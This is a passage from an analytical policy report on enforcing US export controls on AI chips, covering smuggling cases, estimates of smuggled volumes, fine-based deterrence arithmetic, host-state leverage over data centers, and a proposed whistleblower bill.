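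Prosecutors also say in the indictment that the conspirators showed non-working replica servers to the manufacturer's own auditors in August 2025 and later to a Commerce Department officer. The sampling arithmetic in the section on audits holds only if inspectors can tell a real server from a fake one, which may require switching on the sampled machines.

Lui's case is the least advanced, and he hasn't been tried. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and quotes an FBI official who says that Lui sold to the Chinese government.

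Sentences for conspiring to violate the export control act may be much lighter than the 20-year maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough (2026), *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*. This is one case, and judges weigh the defendant's role as well as the value of the goods.

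#### How many chips got through

At Hao Global's price per chip, the $970 million involved in the three cases would buy about 42,000 chips, which is a rough count of those prosecutors know about. The actual number in these cases is probably lower, because complete servers with newer chips cost more per chip and some of Hao Global's shipments were only attempted.

The most useful estimate of the total was made in 2025 by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using press reports and other public evidence, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would come to 2.2 billion TPP, about one and a half times what the US government approved for G42. The range is so wide because nobody has a count, and the estimate is now two years behind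 the market.

CSIS cites a higher figure of over 1 million chips moved through gray markets since October 2022, but gives no method. The figure is also for chips that Nvidia had downgraded to sell legally in China before the rules tightened, so it isn't clear how many arrived illegally.

#### Whether the fines are big enough

In the twelve months to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China, according to Fortune (2026). Two companies accounted for most of it. Applied Materials was to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary, and Cadence Design Systems was to pay $95 million over chip design technology. If the total includes both in full, about $73 million was for everything else, including AI chips.

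The Applied Materials fine was exactly twice the value of the shipments, which is the most BIS can impose for a civil violation of that size. Put that ceiling into the inequality from the first section. If *V* is the value of the goods, then *S* = 2*V*, and the fine deters only if

*d* × *a* × 2*V* > *G*

A distributor with a 20% margin gains 0.2*V*, so a chance of more than 10% of being caught and fined is enough to deter it. A smuggler who can sell the chips for twice what they cost gains *V*, so the chance must be above 50%. The chance of catching smugglers is surely lower than that if anything like 140,000 chips got through in a year. The threat of prison makes up some of the difference for individuals within reach of American police. BIS may be unable to collect even the 2*V* fine from a foreign operator with no American assets.

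### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

Since November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also threatened governments with the import restrictions, new license requirements and lower export status already mentioned. These measures would affect a whole country, including operators who had done nothing wrong, but like the threat to put India on the license list, they give a government a reason to police its companies. BIS also lists Entity List designations and temporary export bans as penalties for the foreign persons involved in evasion.

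How much each threat matters depends on what the country has left to lose. Malaysian buyers already need licenses, so a new license requirement would change little there, while restrictions on Malaysian electronics could do serious damage. Those restrictions would also hurt American chipmakers with factories in Malaysia, which would certainly object to Washington. India has more to lose from a license requirement or a lower status, because it currently faces neither. Lowering the UAE's status would also end its standing permission for military goods, which makes this punishment even less likely for a wartime ally.

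The rule's summary doesn't explain what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that hides a breach surely qualifies. Malaysia's position in November was less clear, since its trade minister wanted shipping records before investigating a company and its law doesn't require data centers to identify their users. BIS could call that tolerance or ordinary due process. The vagueness may keep host governments nervous, which BIS might want, but a government that wants to comply can't tell when it has done enough.

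### What the host state holds

The host state can stop chips that are already running, which the supplier state can't, because it controls the electricity, the permits and the police. If Abu Dhabi decided that an operator had cheated, it could close the site the same day, while Washington, without kill switches in the chips, could only refuse to send more. Enforcement against a private operator can therefore be very strong if the host state cooperates, but it's weak if the host state owns the operator, as Saudi Arabia does, or would be embarrassed by a finding of breach.

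A country with physical custody of an asset can also keep it from its legal owner. After Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia kept several hundred passenger jets that its airlines had leased from foreign companies and moved them onto its own register. The lessors still legally owned the planes, and many sued their insurers in London to recover their losses. No Gulf or Asian host currently has any reason to do this to Google or Oracle, but American ownership of the servers may not determine who would control them if relations broke down.

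An American company in that position also couldn't take the government of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India or Malaysia to international arbitration under an investment treaty, because the United States has none with them. It would have to rely on its contract, or on a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host country. Singapore is the exception, because its free trade agreement with the United States lets American investors bring such claims.

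Sovereign immunity gives the host only limited protection. US law generally shields foreign states from lawsuits, but it makes an exception for commercial activity, and running a data center is clearly a commercial activity. The Supreme Court decided in 2003 that a company counts as part of a foreign state only if the state itself directly owns a majority of it, so Humain, which the state holds through its investment fund and its oil company, might not qualify. In a 2023 case against the Turkish bank Halkbank, the Court held that the immunity statute doesn't protect state-owned companies from criminal prosecution. Most importantly, refusing an export license isn't a lawsuit, so immunity doesn't apply to it. Immunity would matter mainly if BIS tried to collect a fine from a state's own property.

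The host's investments in the United States offer a different kind of security against a breach. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that trading partners can make promises credible by exchanging something like hostages, assets that lose their value if the relationship fails. Emirati money in American data centers works this way, since the UAE can't easily move a half-built site in Texas. But if Washington froze the investment, the American partners in that site would suffer too, and a freeze would normally take emergency powers that no president has used over an export breach of this kind. The UAE can also slow down investments it hasn't yet made. On balance, the investments probably make both a complete break and a moderate punishment less likely.

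### Chips already installed and chips still to come

In 1971, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way foreign investors lose leverage once their investment is in place. A mining company can demand good terms before it digs because the host state wants the mine. Once the mine is there, the company can't take it away, and the host can rewrite the terms. A chip supplier loses leverage in a similar way after delivery, because an operator that already has 35,000 chips can run them without the US government's goodwill.

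Cutting off spare parts wouldn't change that quickly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would be

220 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 9%

and many of those faults were probably repairable. A data center without parts or new software would shrink slowly and become harder to secure. ZTE stopped in four weeks because it needed American components for every product it made.

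The threat recovers because chips lose their value faster than mines do. Suppose an operator's chips earn $1 billion in their first year, and that rents on a given chip fall by 30% a year as better ones arrive. With no new chips, it earns

1 + 0.70 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 ≈ $2.8 billion

over five years. An operator that kept its equipment current might have earned the full $5 billion, though it would have had to pay for the new chips. The cutoff costs nothing in the first year and about $760 million of revenue in the fifth. So an operator with a short horizon, or one expecting Washington to relent within a year or two, has little to fear. If chips are scarce and old ones hold their rents, the threat is weaker still.

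In 1987, Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, found support for this pattern in manufacturing industries across developing countries. He saw little sign that host governments gained power over foreign investors as time passed, and he connected this with technology that kept changing and that the hosts couldn't supply themselves.

Research on government debt has a sharper version of the argument. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz showed in 1981 that a country may repay its loans just because default would shut it out of future ones. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff replied in 1989 that this threat fails if the country can invest the money it didn't repay and draw on that instead of borrowing. Similarly, exclusion from American chips works only until a Chinese or other supplier can fill the order. For now, China can't meet even its own demand. CSIS warns that strict American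 terms bring the alternative closer, and compares the chips to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control of its software. Each time Washington uses its leverage, other buyers have more reason to find a second supplier.

The UAE is still early in this process. The 200 megawatts now complete in Abu Dhabi are 4% of the planned campus, and G42's approval lapses in April 2027 unless BIS renews it. War has also given American tenants some leverage, because a tenant that can earn more at home has less reason to tolerate a landlord's breach. Just Security modeled a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs outside the computing equipment, and yearly war insurance of 0.5% of the investment, and found that returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

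### Whether Washington would punish a partner

The last of the four conditions for enforceability is a sanction, and the administration's record of imposing one is mixed. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported that on the day in December 2025 when prosecutors announced the Hao Global case, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The Wire China noted that many of the smuggled chips were H200s. The two decisions don't strictly contradict each other, because a license can carry conditions that smugglers avoid, and legal sales may even reduce what smugglers earn. Still, a foreign operator considering a breach could reasonably conclude that exports prosecuted this year may be licensed next year.

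Washington has also sought investment from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, military help from the UAE, and trade terms from Malaysia. Just Security judges that in July 2026 the UAE gave no new security commitments or visible concessions on China or Russia in return for its better export status, apart from a reported promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned. It also notes that the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centers had been conditions of export licenses, so they ended when the licenses did. BIS restored a similar limit four months later with the November rule, which also applies in the UAE. The rule fills much of the gap, though BIS no longer receives an application from each buyer.

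#### The World Liberty stake

The harshest doubt about Washington's willingness to enforce safety commitments concerns a January 2025 deal in which a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy a stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for about half a billion dollars. The family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, also helped found the business.

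The administration and World Liberty deny that the sale had anything to do with chips. The White House has said that Trump's assets are in a trust his children manage and that he has no conflict of interest. Trump said he hadn't known of the purchase and that his sons handle the business. Helberg argues that the UAE got nothing it couldn't otherwise have had. This is the more substantive reply, because it would hold even if everyone had known about the stake.

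The purchase came before the chip approvals, but that timing supports the critics less than it may seem to. G42 still waited ten months for about a third of the chips it had wanted each year, while officials argued over China and investment. There are also ordinary explanations for the UAE's better export status in July 2026, including its part in the war with Iran. But even if the payment didn't buy a particular decision, it could make officials reluctant to punish G42 later, and the approval dates wouldn't reveal that.

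The second possibility matters more for enforcement, and neither side can disprove it until there is a breach to punish. A host government that believed the stake protected it might take more risks, even if it was wrong. An operator that expects to lose its access in 2029 whatever it does also has less reason to keep its commitments until then, and Just Security expects that the UAE's status could be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes.

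### The whistleblower bill

One proposal in Congress would slightly narrow the officials' discretion. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, would pay people who report illegal exports. Warner's office announced on May 22, 2026 that the Senate had passed it unanimously (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*).

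A whistleblower whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30% of what BIS collects. On a fine as large as Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The fines would pay for the program, which the sponsors modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's.

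This would probably help most with detection. Singapore's inquiry into server fraud began with an anonymous tip, and employees are usually the ones who know that a customer is fake. The deadline would also make it harder for BIS to put off investigating a complaint against a favored partner, although it could still investigate and then do nothing.

However, the reward depends on a collected fine, which limits it where checks are weakest. Someone at an American server maker who reports a false order could receive a large reward, because the company can pay a fine. If a technician in Johor reports a local operator, BIS might put the operator on the Entity List, which brings in no money, so the technician would get no reward. The bill's protection against retaliation would also be hard to enforce against a Malaysian or Emirati employer, and the technician might break local confidentiality law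 by reporting.

The House still had to act on the bill when its sponsors announced the Senate vote, and by early December there were no reports that it had become law.
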